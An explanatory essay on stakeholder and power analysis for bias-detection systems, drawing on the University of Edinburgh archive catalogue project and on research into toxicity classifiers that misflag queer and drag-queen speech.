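# Stakeholders and power in research on biased language: who is included, who is left out and who benefits

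## What stakeholder analysis is for in research on biased language

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. Some of these, called bias-detection systems, mark passages in a body of text, such as an archive's catalogue, a run of newspapers or a stream of online posts, as possibly biased so that a person can review them. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as bias, and people disagree about it. One reader may find wording demeaning that another finds accurate, and the people the text describes may be long dead. Researchers use stakeholder analysis to deal with this disagreement. They list the people and organisations that affect the system or are affected by it (its stakeholders), work out which of them hold power over it, and settle who takes part in which decisions.

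An entry in the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue shows how hard it can be to identify biased language. It describes Dr Susan Binnie Anderson (1898–1975), who as a young married woman with two small children "found it difficult to keep her medical career going". She twice tried to return full-time, but "this just wasn't to be". The entry contains no insults, so a program that searched for offensive words would miss it. Yet Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, point out that a reader could take it to assume that marriage and motherhood rule out a career in medicine. The entry doesn't mention the social pressures on women doctors of her time, or whether her husband's career suffered. Havens and colleagues accept that other readers will find no bias in it.

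### Finding bias and removing it

Most machine-learning research on bias aims to remove it, either by assembling more balanced training text or by altering the model afterwards. A common target is the word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar ways. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from their training text, and several teams have tried to correct the numbers. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg reported in 2019 that these corrections hid gender bias without removing it. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020) build on that result in *Situated Data, Situated Systems*. They argue that all language records somebody's interpretation, so nobody can eliminate bias from it, and researchers would do better to make it visible.

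A bias-detection system marks passages for review but does not change them. People label a sample of passages using an agreed list of labels, and a program trains on that sample until it can predict labels for other passages. A person then reviews the marked passages and decides whether to leave the wording, add a note or rewrite it. In the 2020 plan for Edinburgh, a marked passage counts only as potentially biased until someone who works with the text has checked it. An archivist who later tried the system similarly described it as "a way to flag something that might be problematic", after which a cataloguer has to go back to the entry.

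Archives have practical reasons to mark biased language rather than delete it. When Edinburgh staff first saw labels on their own descriptions, some worried that the labels marked words for removal. One said that many women appear in old records only as "Mrs" and a surname, and would lose what identity they have if the "Mrs" were removed. The researchers explained that the labels only made possible bias easier to find. Old and offensive terms also help historians search. WiredGov's *Addressing offensive terminology in our catalogue*, a 2026 statement from an archive whose records span a thousand years, warns that substitute terms may make "hidden histories" harder to research, though the archive still wants to change how it treats such words.

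In 2020, Havens and her co-authors called eliminating bias impossible, but their conclusion advised researchers to put eliminating it at the centre of their work. By the time of her doctoral thesis, *Recalibrating machine learning for social biases* (2024), Havens had settled on acknowledging social biases rather than removing them. Marking biases also has a weakness, because an unmarked entry can look unbiased when the list of labels didn't include its kind of bias.

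### Two kinds of harm

What belongs on the stakeholder list depends on which harms the researchers have in mind. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a distinction between two kinds. Representational harm occurs when a system shows some social groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. As an example of the last, Havens and her co-authors cite a description of a group portrait that names Laurencin, Apollinaire and Picasso, then adds "his mistress" without giving her name. Allocative harm (Blodgett and her co-authors write "allocational") occurs when a system unfairly denies people a resource or an opportunity. The researcher Kate Crawford's example, as Gizmodo reported it, is software that decides on mortgage applications.

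A catalogue doesn't allocate jobs or loans, so the harm it does is mostly representational. Havens and colleagues draw partly on evidence to argue that this harm still matters. They cite a psychological study by Sigal Vainapel and others, in which women rated their own motivation and the value of a task lower on a questionnaire that said "he" throughout than on one that said "he or she". Men's answers did not differ. This supports the idea that wording can change how people see themselves, but it is a single study that sorted everyone into two genders, and a questionnaire is very different from a catalogue entry about a dead doctor. Blodgett and her co-authors argue that a demeaning representation is harmful in its own right, whatever follows from it, because language is one of the means by which societies rank groups of people.

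*Back to the Communities* (2025) adopts a later scheme of five harms, which adds quality-of-service, interpersonal and wider social harms to the original pair. Bias-detection systems can also cause quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. For example, a program might reliably mark slights against women but miss slights against Travellers.

### How power became a subject

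In December 2017 Crawford, then at Microsoft, gave a keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Long Beach, one of the main gatherings of machine-learning researchers. Nearly 8,000 people attended the conference, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. Crawford observed that "bias" has a technical meaning in machine learning, roughly an error in estimation or sampling, and that her colleagues paid much less attention to how their systems affected different groups unequally. She named two kinds of harm to look for, allocative and representational.

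Blodgett and her co-authors tested how far NLP researchers had taken this into account. They collected every paper they could find, up to May 2020, that analysed social bias in NLP systems for written text, which gave them 146 papers. They searched the field's main archive by keyword, then followed citations to and from the papers they found. For each paper, they recorded which harm the researchers gave as their reason for the work and which harm their technique measured or reduced.

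| Category | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and features of language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

A paper can appear in more than one row. In the first row, researchers justified their work by pointing to lost jobs and loans, but then almost always measured something else. About a third of the papers (32%) gave no apparent ethical reason and treated bias as a matter of system performance. Even papers with a clear motive often didn't explain which behaviour was harmful, how, to whom and why.

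Blodgett and her co-authors drew three recommendations from this. Researchers should ground their work in what other disciplines know about language and social hierarchy. They should state openly why they consider a system's behaviour harmful, and to whom. They should also start from the experience of the communities that a system affects, and examine and rethink the power relations between those communities and technologists. Stakeholder analysis helps with the last of these. On this argument, even with better data and better models, technologists still decide how to build the system, and hardly anyone asks whether to build it at all.

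Blodgett and her co-authors use African-American English as their case study. Programs that score posts for offensiveness gave higher scores to tweets with features of this variety than to tweets without them. Maarten Sap and colleagues had found that annotators, the people who label the training examples, were significantly less likely to call such tweets offensive when they had information about dialect. So part of the fault lay in who did the labelling and what they knew about the speakers, not only in a lack of data. Exclusion can also start before any data is collected. Blodgett and her co-authors repeat a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who asked why the company's speech recognition covered Australian, Singaporean and Indian English but not African-American English. His boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market. The anecdote is third-hand,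 but it describes a decision that measuring a finished system would not reveal.

The survey's support is limited in two ways. First, it covers bias in NLP systems but leaves out papers that use such systems to measure bias in text, which is what a bias-detection system does. Havens and her co-authors applied its advice to this related problem, which seems reasonable because a program that labels wording as biased depends on a judgement about harm even more plainly than a translation program does. Second, the survey shows that papers reasoned badly about harm, but it does not test whether working with affected communities produces better systems. The case for doing so rests on argument and on examples from other fields.

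Measurement, at least, has advanced since 2020. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate the ethics of AI systems, lists 104 measures of representational harm. Even with this many measures, it is still an open question who chose what to measure.

### Situated knowledge and data feminism

The Edinburgh researchers draw on feminist philosophy of science to explain why it matters who chooses, even when the choice is careful. Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988) attacks what she calls "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She argues that all knowledge comes from a particular place and body, and that people who admit this can answer for their claims in a way that a supposedly neutral observer cannot. She is equally critical of relativism, the view that every standpoint is as good as any other, because she thinks it also dodges responsibility. Harding's *Rethinking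 Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) also argues that knowledge can be both real and socially situated. Her practical advice is to "start thought from marginalized lives", because people disadvantaged by a set of rules are well placed to notice those rules.

Researchers on a bias-detection project should therefore record who produced the labels, where and when. They should also begin with people who are minoritised, meaning that a social setting puts them at a disadvantage. The same person can be minoritised in one setting and dominant in another. Haraway thought there was good reason to trust the view from below, but she saw a serious danger of romanticising it or claiming to speak from it, and she did not think the less powerful were exempt from criticism. So consulting a member of an affected group does not settle whether a passage is biased.

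In the Edinburgh method, Havens and her co-authors tell researchers to start from minoritised people and also to weigh the insights of all stakeholder groups equally. The second instruction is a little at odds with Haraway, one of the method's sources, who regarded the "equality" of positions as a refusal of critical inquiry. A researcher who follows the method still has to decide what to do when an archivist and a member of the community being described want different words.

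In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) turned ideas of this kind into a practical guide for people who work with data. They ask who does data science, for whom, and with whose interests in mind, and they offer seven principles. The first two are to examine how power works and to challenge it where it is unequal. The other five are to value what people know through feeling and bodily experience, to question binary categories and rankings, to draw on many perspectives, to read data in light of the social conditions that produced them, and to credit the work behind them. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restates their structural view of power, in which some groups have unearned advantages because people like them designed the systems, and others are disadvantaged because nobody designed the systems with them in mind. It also proposes two more principles, on environmental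 impact and consent. The consent principle is hard to apply to archives because many of the people they concern cannot be asked. The material in the Edinburgh catalogue, for example, goes back to the first century AD.

### The Edinburgh project

The University of Edinburgh dates from 1583, and its archive has inherited descriptions from many generations of cataloguers. Its staff had begun to question those descriptions before any NLP researcher arrived. In *Introducing the University Archives*, Rachel Hosker, the University Archivist, recalls that she and her colleagues started to ask how the descriptions represented people, and whether they were accurate or biased with regard to gender, culture and faith. Her team gave its catalogue data to Lucy Havens, then a doctoral student, to analyse for gender bias. Havens and her co-authors acknowledge that the team was already discussing and changing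 its language when they joined, so better wording in the catalogue is not by itself evidence that the software improved it.

Archivists call this kind of revision critical cataloguing, and they do most of it by hand, which is difficult at scale. The Library of Congress, an extreme case, adds about 10,000 items a day and has some 3,200 employees, only a fraction of whom catalogue. Edinburgh had no systematic way to measure bias in its catalogue. In 2020 the researchers extracted the text of three descriptive fields from the public online catalogue. These fields covered the people and places behind the material, its contents, and who had written the description and when. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 68,448 sentences from 1,231 collections.

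Their method has three activities, which they recommend running in parallel because each informs the others:

- **Examining power relations.** The researchers identify the stakeholders, in five groups that run from themselves to the people described, and study who dominates and who is minoritised. Where they can, they do this through participatory action research, in which the people concerned help to run the study.
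- **Explaining the bias in focus.** They define the kind of bias they are looking for and how it relates to other kinds.
- **Applying NLP methods.** They label text, train a system and test it, and they document the choices they make along the way.

At Edinburgh, the researchers first met staff to learn about the archive's policies, tried out their extraction on a single collection, and then met staff again to discuss the problems that biased language caused for staff and visitors. The second meeting helped the researchers identify stakeholders and confirmed that a detection system would be useful. They chose to study gender because staff had concluded that people who do not identify as male were underrepresented in the collections. A different starting point can lead to a different focus. Archives and Records Council Wales' *Revising Archival Descriptions* describes a similar search for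 biased and offensive wording, funded through the Welsh Government's Anti-Racist Wales Action Plan.

The method also allows for stopping, since Havens and her co-authors write that the best decision may be not to build a system if its likely harms outweigh its benefits. The Edinburgh team went ahead, and Havens, Terras and colleagues (2022) published the list of labels and the labelled text in *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation*. The thesis followed in 2024, with models trained on 11,888 descriptions that carried 55,260 labels. In 2025 the team reported on a workshop where ten of the university's archivists, curators and other collections staff judged the results. Havens has since taken the models to Newcastle University, where the Special Collections team is to use them to examine how its catalogues name and describe people, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's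 *Finding her name in the archive*.

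## Listing who is affected by a bias-detection system

Researchers need to list the people and organisations involved in a bias-detection system before they can study who holds power over it. For a catalogue, these include the people it describes, the historians who read it and some who are easy to miss, such as a donor whose notes a cataloguer copied decades ago.

One way to find them is to follow the text through everything that happens to it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, do something similar for commercial AI. They sort companies and people by what each contributes on the way from chips and raw data to the finished product, and they allow one company to fill several roles. A catalogue has a shorter chain. At Edinburgh it runs like this:

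1. Someone writes a description. Employees, interns and volunteers have all done so, working from the item itself, from papers that came with it, and from outside authorities such as the Library of Congress's list of subject headings.
2. The archive, which belongs to the university, stores the description and publishes it in the online catalogue.
3. Researchers copy the text and annotators label it. The 2020 plan was for one member of the research team to label alongside a second annotator, following a rule book that the team would write with a gender studies expert at a North American university.
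4. Researchers train a model on the labels and test it.
5. An archivist reviews the passages the model has marked.
6. Visitors read the catalogue. Until about 2015 cataloguers wrote mostly for colleagues, who then helped visitors find things.
7. Other people reuse the labelled text or the model.

At each step, the researcher notes who handles the text, whose rules they follow and who is affected by the result. Most of the people described in the text take no part in any of the steps.

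### The five groups

Havens and colleagues define stakeholders by whether they provide, manage, use or appear in the text. With the researchers added, there are five groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it at Edinburgh | Who is near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The four authors of the 2020 paper (three female, one male; American, German and Scots) | The second annotator and the gender studies expert |
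| Producers of the text | Current and former staff, interns and volunteers who wrote descriptions | Donors whose own notes the cataloguers used |
| Institutions that give access | The archive and its university | Bodies whose cataloguing standards the archive follows |
| People described | Everyone whom the descriptions are about | Their relatives and descendants |
| Users of the text | Visitors who read the online catalogue | Developers who train other systems on the labelled text |

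The list separates the people who wrote the descriptions from the institution that employed them, which is useful because their interests can differ. Edinburgh staff told the researchers that cataloguers had tried for many years to be as neutral as possible, but that the latest generation of archivists thinks neutrality is impossible. A retired cataloguer could reasonably see a flag on an old entry as criticism for following the rules of the time.

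The fifth group covers people who use the catalogue, not people who use the detection software. At Edinburgh, the software's users would be archivists, whom the list counts as producers. Archivists also speak for the institution. A researcher who meets with archive staff is therefore hearing from the same few people in three roles, and could easily mistake this for consulting three groups.

### Who the five groups leave out

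Annotators are the most serious omission. The Edinburgh team's data statement, a document that records where a dataset came from and who worked on it, has a heading for annotators, but the stakeholder list leaves them out unless they count as researchers. Annotators' judgements shape every flag the system later produces. They also have to read the material that the team suspects is demeaning. Havens and colleagues, citing ethical concerns about crowdsourcing platforms, promised to pay anyone they employed for this work at least the minimum wage.

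Annotators have more at stake than pay. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One was a content moderator they call Fiona, whose employer had warned her that the job might be "slightly challenging". She ended up watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. Another interviewee, an annotator for a mental-health company, could turn down any session she found too distressing and get a different one. Archive descriptions are much milder than war footage, but a project that labels them could easily offer the same choice.

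Donors and descendants fit into the existing groups, but someone has to name them. Individual collectors gathered some of Edinburgh's records and wrote the documentation that came with them, so some wording that looks like a cataloguer's may be a donor's. Under its take-down policy, the archive will remove or anonymise information about a person if that person or someone connected to them asks, so descendants already have some standing. Havens and colleagues said they would follow the same policy with their copy of the text. The policy does not settle how far a relative can speak for the dead.

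Standards bodies are harder to place among those affected. The Library of Congress subject headings once used "Jewish Question" where they now use "Jews", and cataloguers who followed them could have copied the older term in good faith. Havens and colleagues also cite Melissa Adler's finding that the headings treat people outside heterosexual and binary gender norms as "deviations". If a detection system flags such a term at Edinburgh, an archivist there can add a note to the entry, but only the Library of Congress can change the heading for everyone else, and the flag doesn't reach it.

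The list also omits funders, who can decide what kind of bias a project looks for before anyone consults a stakeholder. The Welsh project on archive descriptions, for example, had anti-racism funding, so studying gender alone would have been odd.

Reuse affects people the original researchers may never meet. The Edinburgh team planned from the start to offer its labelled text as a historical complement to datasets built from news, Wikipedia and social media. The models are now going to Newcastle, so the people in Newcastle's catalogues have a stake in labels that others chose for Edinburgh's catalogues. Annotators and standards bodies probably deserve their own rows, because they shape the words or the labels and their interests don't match those of any group already listed. The rest need only a named entry within one of the five groups.

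### Rival definitions of a stakeholder

Whether all these people belong on the list depends on the meaning of "stakeholder", a term that entered management theory through R. Edward Freeman's 1984 work. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, distinguish a wide and a narrow definition. The wide one covers anyone who can affect what a firm sets out to do or be affected by it. The narrow one covers only those whose support the firm needs to exist. Applied to a detection system, the wide definition includes everyone discussed so far. The narrow one includes the university, the archive staff, the researchers and any funder, but excludes the people described, because the project could run without their support.

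Value sensitive design, a method Batya Friedman developed for building technology around the values of the people it affects, classifies stakeholders differently. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without interacting with either. An archivist who reads the flags is a direct stakeholder, and a person described in the catalogue is an indirect one. The Library of Congress is neither, since it doesn't use the Edinburgh system and has almost nothing to gain or lose from it. Later versions of the method add "key" stakeholders, whom the technology affects significantly, and let the researcher choose them.

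In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a way to rank stakeholders, usually called the salience model. It ranks parties by power (the ability to get what they want), legitimacy (a claim that others accept as proper) and urgency (a claim that is critical and can't wait). A stakeholder has at least one of the three, and the combination determines its priority. A party with only urgency, such as a researcher rushing to meet a paper deadline, ranks low. Mitchell and his co-authors compare such people to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears".

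The model suits a manager with limited time better than it suits an archive. The university has power and legitimacy. A living person who asks the archive to take down an entry has legitimacy and urgency, and the policy gives them some power. Dr Anderson, the doctor in the Edinburgh catalogue, has legitimacy at most. If researchers simply counted attributes, they would rank the people the catalogue describes near the bottom, even though the project exists largely for their sake.

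### Is everyone a stakeholder?

The usual objection to the wide definitions is that they don't limit who counts as a stakeholder. Ajmani, Houtti and their co-authors make this objection precise with an imaginary program that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend, for a judge to consider in sentencing. They take two premises from value sensitive design. The first is that a person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the program or it affects them. The second is that designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

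If the program predicts too much reoffending, courts may send more people to prison, which would raise the income of a for-profit prison's owner. Because the program affects the owner, the owner counts as a stakeholder under the definition, and designers should value the owner's perspective. Ajmani and colleagues think this conclusion is plainly wrong.

They also argue that the definition leaves out people who ought to have a say, such as a legislator who makes sentencing policy but will never use the program. One could reply that the program affects her through her voters, or that she might one day be a defendant. But the second reply makes everybody a stakeholder, and it makes a corrupt legislator a more central one than an honest one. To rule out such replies, they imagine an alien whom the people of Earth have properly elected to make their policy, and who lives light-years away, where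 nothing on Earth can affect it. The alien has a legitimate say over the program but is not a stakeholder under the definition.

Freeman's wide definition covers this case better, because the alien can affect the program even if the program can't affect the alien. The gap appears only when a definition omits "can affect", as value sensitive design does for anyone who doesn't use the system. This matters in an archive, because a definition without "can affect" would leave out the Library of Congress.

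Ajmani and colleagues suggest two fixes. The first counts only people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, but only because the example assumes that the owner isn't a paying client. An owner who bought the program would have a contract and would count. It is also doubtful that this fix includes the alien, because being elected gives the alien authority over the program without necessarily creating an obligation to the alien. The second fix keeps the wide definition and uses critical race theory to set priorities, so that systemically marginalised people come first. A defendant from a racial minority who has a previous conviction then takes priority over the prison owner when their views conflict.

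The problem of the prison owner also arises in bias detection. A hate-speech filter affects the white nationalists whose posts it marks, so the wide definitions count them as stakeholders. The first repair may not exclude them, because a platform has terms of service with all its account holders. The second deals with them more easily, but someone must say who is marginalised and in what setting, which the Edinburgh method already requires.

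Much of the difficulty comes from the second premise, that everyone on the list should have a say in the design. Researchers don't have to accept it. They can list the prison owner to track the owner's interests without asking the owner for advice.

Two of the same researchers had earlier argued for considering people less directly connected to a system. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one, such as volunteer moderators whose work ends up as training data. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that, on this view, almost everyone who uses the internet contributes, and they suggest more rigorous stakeholder analysis for specific problems as one way to address this. They interviewed 12 people, three from each role, recruited through channels such as research groups, advocacy lists and moderator forums.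 The interviews are evidence that people like Fiona exist, but they can't be used to estimate how many there are.

Hopkins and colleagues count as stakeholders only those with "something at risk", and warn against a list so broad that it includes all the world's misery. They use power and urgency as criteria but not legitimacy, because they consider AI supply chains too new to have settled ways of deciding whose claims are legitimate. Their main categories exclude regulators, which they treat as outsiders that can intervene. Excluding outsiders would be a mistake for a catalogue where an outside body supplied some of the words. A workable rule is to start from Freeman's broad definition and list someone only if the researcher can name what they stand to gain, lose or decide. The researcher then ranks those listed and gives reasons for the ranking.

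### What a missed bias costs, and what a false flag costs

A bias-detection system can harm these groups by missing biased wording or by flagging harmless wording. Havens and colleagues don't break these harms down by group, but we can infer them fairly directly from what each group does with the text.

| Group | Cost of a missed bias | Cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They report less bias than there is, and anyone who reuses their model inherits the gap | They report too much bias, and staff stop trusting the system |
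| Producers of the text | Cataloguers don't learn that a habitual phrase is a problem and go on using it | Someone has to defend careful wording against a charge of bias |
| Institutions that give access | The archive keeps publishing the phrase and may think the entry is clean | Staff lose time, and may rewrite an entry that was better before |
| People described | A slight against them stays in public view | A reviewer may remove a true detail, or a word they chose for themselves |
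| Users of the text | Readers take a slanted account as fact | Readers lose a useful search term, or see so many warnings that they ignore them |

For an archive, the left-hand column is usually the more worrying. Suppose the system wrongly flagged one in twenty of the 68,448 sentences that the team extracted. Staff would have to check about 3,400 harmless sentences, which is tedious but would take only some 57 hours at a minute each. A missed bias can stay for as long as the catalogue does, because nobody has a reason to look for it. An archive can therefore tolerate a fair number of false flags, provided that reviewers don't start accepting the system's output without reading the entry.

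### When a filter flags the people it is meant to protect

The balance changes when software acts on a flag by itself, as it can on social media. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) tested Perspective, a tool from Jigsaw (formerly Google Ideas) that scores how "toxic" a text is, on tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. Linguists had already described how LGBTQ people use mock impoliteness, insults that aren't meant as insults, to help one another cope with hostility. Reading the tweets closely, the researchers found that the tool had missed the different meanings that conventionally offensive words can have in LGBTQ speech.

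The opposite error, missing hateful language, has much the same cause. White supremacists often don't use profanity, according to ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, so a filter based on swear words will miss what they write.

In the archive, the person who writes the text is not the person it describes. A drag queen on Twitter writes the text, is often its subject, and is one of the people a hate-speech filter is supposed to protect. Both kinds of error therefore affect the same people, who see abuse get through and their own jokes marked as abuse. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) measured scores, not deletions, and the platform decides what happens to a high-scoring post. The paper does cite research in which transgender people lost a disproportionate share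 of posts to moderation.

An undated web page, *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, reports a retest on 20 examples from the 2021 study, ten of harmless speech that Perspective had flagged and ten of politely worded hatred that it had not. The main toxicity models did somewhat better than before but still had difficulty with the examples. Language models given a definition of hate speech that includes systemic discrimination got about 70 to 80% right on the first attempt. They did very well when they reasoned step by step and the testers combined 12 or 16 attempts. With only 20 examples, a single answer changes a score by five percentage points.

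Dorn and colleagues tested reclaimed slurs in more detail. They took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, made 109 templates by removing the slurs, and filled each gap with each of eight terms. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results for harm twice, once supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once supposing that the author didn't. Whether a sentence was harmful could therefore depend on who wrote it, which software can't determine from the words alone.

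Five language models did worst on posts that showed signs of coming from a member of the targeted group. None scored above 0.24 on these posts on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false flags and missed cases. Prompting the models to reason about who was speaking helped only a little, which is hard to reconcile with the retest's better results. The scores were low partly because the team built its templates from tweets that another toxicity program had already rated highly toxic. The models are also several generations old. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports that in related work on tweets, Dorn found that the less represented a gender group was, the higher its toxicity scores.

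In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 real sentences containing queer slang, all of which their annotators had judged harmless. Hate-speech classifiers rated slang from African-American and Latine communities as more toxic than slang not linked to a particular ethnic group, so false flags don't affect all LGBTQ people equally. Among the small language models the team compared, those with the least bias on a test of anti-queer stereotypes tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. A developer who ran only the stereotype test could conclude that a model was safe for LGBTQ people even though it handled their slang badly.

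These errors also spread through reuse. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) identifies 241 research papers involving the tool. Researchers used it to measure online discussion in 50 of them, to evaluate language models in 61, and to remove text flagged as toxic from training data in 29. Where the flag was wrong, the filter removed the words of speakers who may never have heard of Perspective and whom no stakeholder list for a comment filter would have included. The service will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but shutting it down won't restore the text that developers have already filtered out.

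## Working out who holds power over the project

The stakeholder list for Edinburgh's catalogue includes both the visitors who read its entries and the university that owns it, but only the university can change the wording. The next step is to work out what each group can do. Havens and colleagues ask researchers to write down which groups are dominant and which are minoritised, and to note where they can't be sure. The answer changes with the setting. For example, an archivist has a good deal of power when a visitor queries an entry, but much less when the university sets the archive's budget.

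The method organises this work around four questions:

1. Who or what does the research include?
2. Who or what does it exclude?
3. How will the researchers define knowledge?
4. Who has agency, and whom could the research empower?

### Where the questions come from

The team adapted these questions from Moore's *A cat's cradle of feminist and other critical approaches to participatory research* (2018) and credited them to her work on feminist community archiving. Moore, a feminist scholar at the University of Edinburgh, looks beyond archives to research done with the groups it concerns, and finds the same issues in feminist, anti-racist, disability and Indigenous scholarship.

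One of her examples shows why "who is excluded?" needs to be a separate question. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published a famous study of a "typical" American city, Muncie in Indiana, and left out its Black residents because they considered them too few to matter. Black people made up a larger share of the population in Muncie than in Chicago, New York or Detroit. Academics and residents later wrote a second book to fill the gap.

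The question about knowledge arose at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built on a toxic waste dump. Lois Gibbs, a resident, became worried about illnesses in her son and other local children. Communities like hers collected their own health data and insisted that it belonged in the scientific record. An archive faces a milder version of this dispute when a reader writes in to say that an entry is demeaning, and staff have to decide whether the letter is evidence about the entry or only a complaint.

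Moore also asks two questions that the Edinburgh version leaves out. The first is who or what is the object of the research. At Edinburgh this is partly the archivists, since the system examines wording that they or their predecessors wrote. Havens and colleagues report that staff at a workshop to assess the trained models described the discussion as "intimidating" and "self-revealing", although the researchers kept telling them that they weren't to blame for biased wording. The second question is who decides what form the results take and who gets access to them. Leaving this one out is probably more serious, because the Edinburgh models are now going to another university's catalogues.

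### Edinburgh's first answers

The team drafted its answers after a group discussion with archive staff, whose experience ranged from one year to more than 20. It published a first version in 2020 and planned to keep revising the answers until the research ended.

In their answers, Havens and colleagues count current staff from several levels of the hierarchy and the research team itself as included. They say the answers account for differences within the team "by default" because everyone on it takes part, but four academics at one university still leave out most kinds of experience. In a note marked "To Do", they add visitors, whom they hoped to find and to choose for their variety.

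The people left out are former staff, the people in the records, and most visitors, since the team had capacity to talk to only some of them. The answers also exclude the historical context of descriptions written before "my lifetime". The singular "my" suggests that one person drafted the answers. Another note lists the task of finding out whether the archive's policies from the 16th century onwards survive, because they might show what drove its collecting.

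In its answer on knowledge, the team planned to label the text by drawing on gender studies and linguistics, and to publish the labels as one interpretation among several. Its reason was that people with different experiences of oppression react differently to the same words. This leaves room for disagreement, but the answer names only those two academic disciplines as sources for the labels and doesn't mention visitors or the people described.

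In the last answer, the researchers have agency because they apply the NLP methods. The research can empower staff by treating them as partners and as experts on archival practice. The team chose gender to empower people who do not identify as male, but the answer contains only this intention and a note to add examples of how the research does this.

Researchers rarely publish gaps like these, and it is useful when they do. By the team's own account, though, the people the project was for had the least say in it. The answer about agency also omits the university, which is on the stakeholder list. The university owns the archive and employs its staff, and it later paid the hired annotators £5,333.76 from internal funds. It could probably have stopped the project more easily than anyone named in the answer.

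In her 2024 thesis, Havens calls the method participatory, which fairly describes her work with archive staff but applies less clearly to visitors. At the workshop on the trained models, it was staff who suggested speaking to people who use the catalogue, because these users "come with knowledge that we don't have".

### The matrix of domination

The four questions help researchers find out who has power, but they don't explain how that power works. For this, Havens and colleagues turn to the matrix of domination, a scheme from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's book *Black Feminist Thought*. It describes four connected domains in which people exercise power. Their own examples are a government body, a court, a museum and an individual person, in that order. An archive has something in all four:

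| Domain | What happens there | Example from an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Institutions organise oppression and privilege | Boards that write cataloguing standards choose the approved terms |
| Disciplinary | Rules and officials manage them | An archivist gets six months to catalogue a collection, too little to research the women in it |
| Hegemonic | Ideas and culture justify them | Readers treat the catalogue as "a kind of non-biased factual resource" |
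| Interpersonal | People experience them | A member of a Traveller community finds a derogatory term for their people in an entry |

Sorting a problem this way helps show who could fix it. For example, an archivist can answer a reader's letter about one entry, but only a board can change a standard. A bias-detection system mainly affects the hegemonic domain, because visible flags make it harder to think of the catalogue as neutral, but it won't give anyone more than six months.

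The boundaries between the rows are loose. A cataloguing standard could just as well go in the disciplinary row, since it controls what an archivist writes from day to day. The matrix also doesn't measure power, so two researchers could fill it in differently and neither would be wrong. It is best used to check that a project hasn't put all the blame on whoever typed the description.

### What archivists can and cannot change

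Archivists are the clearest case of a group that both holds and lacks power. They decide how to describe a person in a catalogue, and that description is the first account of the person many readers see. The ten staff at the workshop recognised this, and one called it "a big responsibility to get right".

They also described what stood in their way. Archivists learn to accept the standards during their training, but one participant now wanted to treat them as a framework and asked who sits on the boards that approve their language. Another thought that social biases were built into the standards, the software that implements them, and "the whole profession". Software also limits archivists because current cataloguing systems don't keep earlier versions of a description, so an archivist who revises an entry may overwrite the evidence of its earlier wording.

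Time was the other constraint. One participant cataloguing a couple's papers wanted to know what part the wife, Mary, had played. Finding out would have meant researching the whole relationship, which "takes you into a three year Ph.D.!", and the archivist had six months. Another participant joked that humanity would die out before anyone could catalogue every website. Staff expected that they would always need "an army of catalogers" that no institution would pay for. Shortages like these also give donors power, because an archive that lacks the resources to write new descriptions may quote the ones that came with the collection.

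This evidence comes from staff at one university, who described their own working conditions while researchers examined their catalogue, so they had some reason to stress their constraints. Still, the constraints are specific, and the lack of time is easy to believe because archivists receive material faster than they can describe it. These constraints don't excuse everything, since an archivist who notices a slight in a single entry doesn't need a board's permission to add a note.

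### Who decides, who is consulted and who can refuse

Broad statements about who has power are hard to check. Asking the same questions about each of the project's decisions is easier.

| Decision | Who decides | Whom they consult | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The researchers, who chose gender | Archive staff, who had already found gender bias in the catalogue | The archive, by declining to help |
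| Categories of bias | The researchers, who adapted an earlier list | Archive staff, in interviews and workshops | Probably nobody outside the team |
| Labels | Five annotators, then the researchers who merge their work | Under the 2020 plan, a gender studies expert, on the rule book | An annotator, but only for her own labels |
| Release of the labelled text | The researchers | The archive, through joint analysis | Unclear, since joint analysis is not a veto |
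| Use of the flags | Archivists, entry by entry | Perhaps visitors, as staff have suggested | An archivist, by leaving the entry alone |
| Withdrawal of personal details | The archive, whose policy is to comply with requests | The person who makes the request | The person described, or someone connected to them, by asking for removal |

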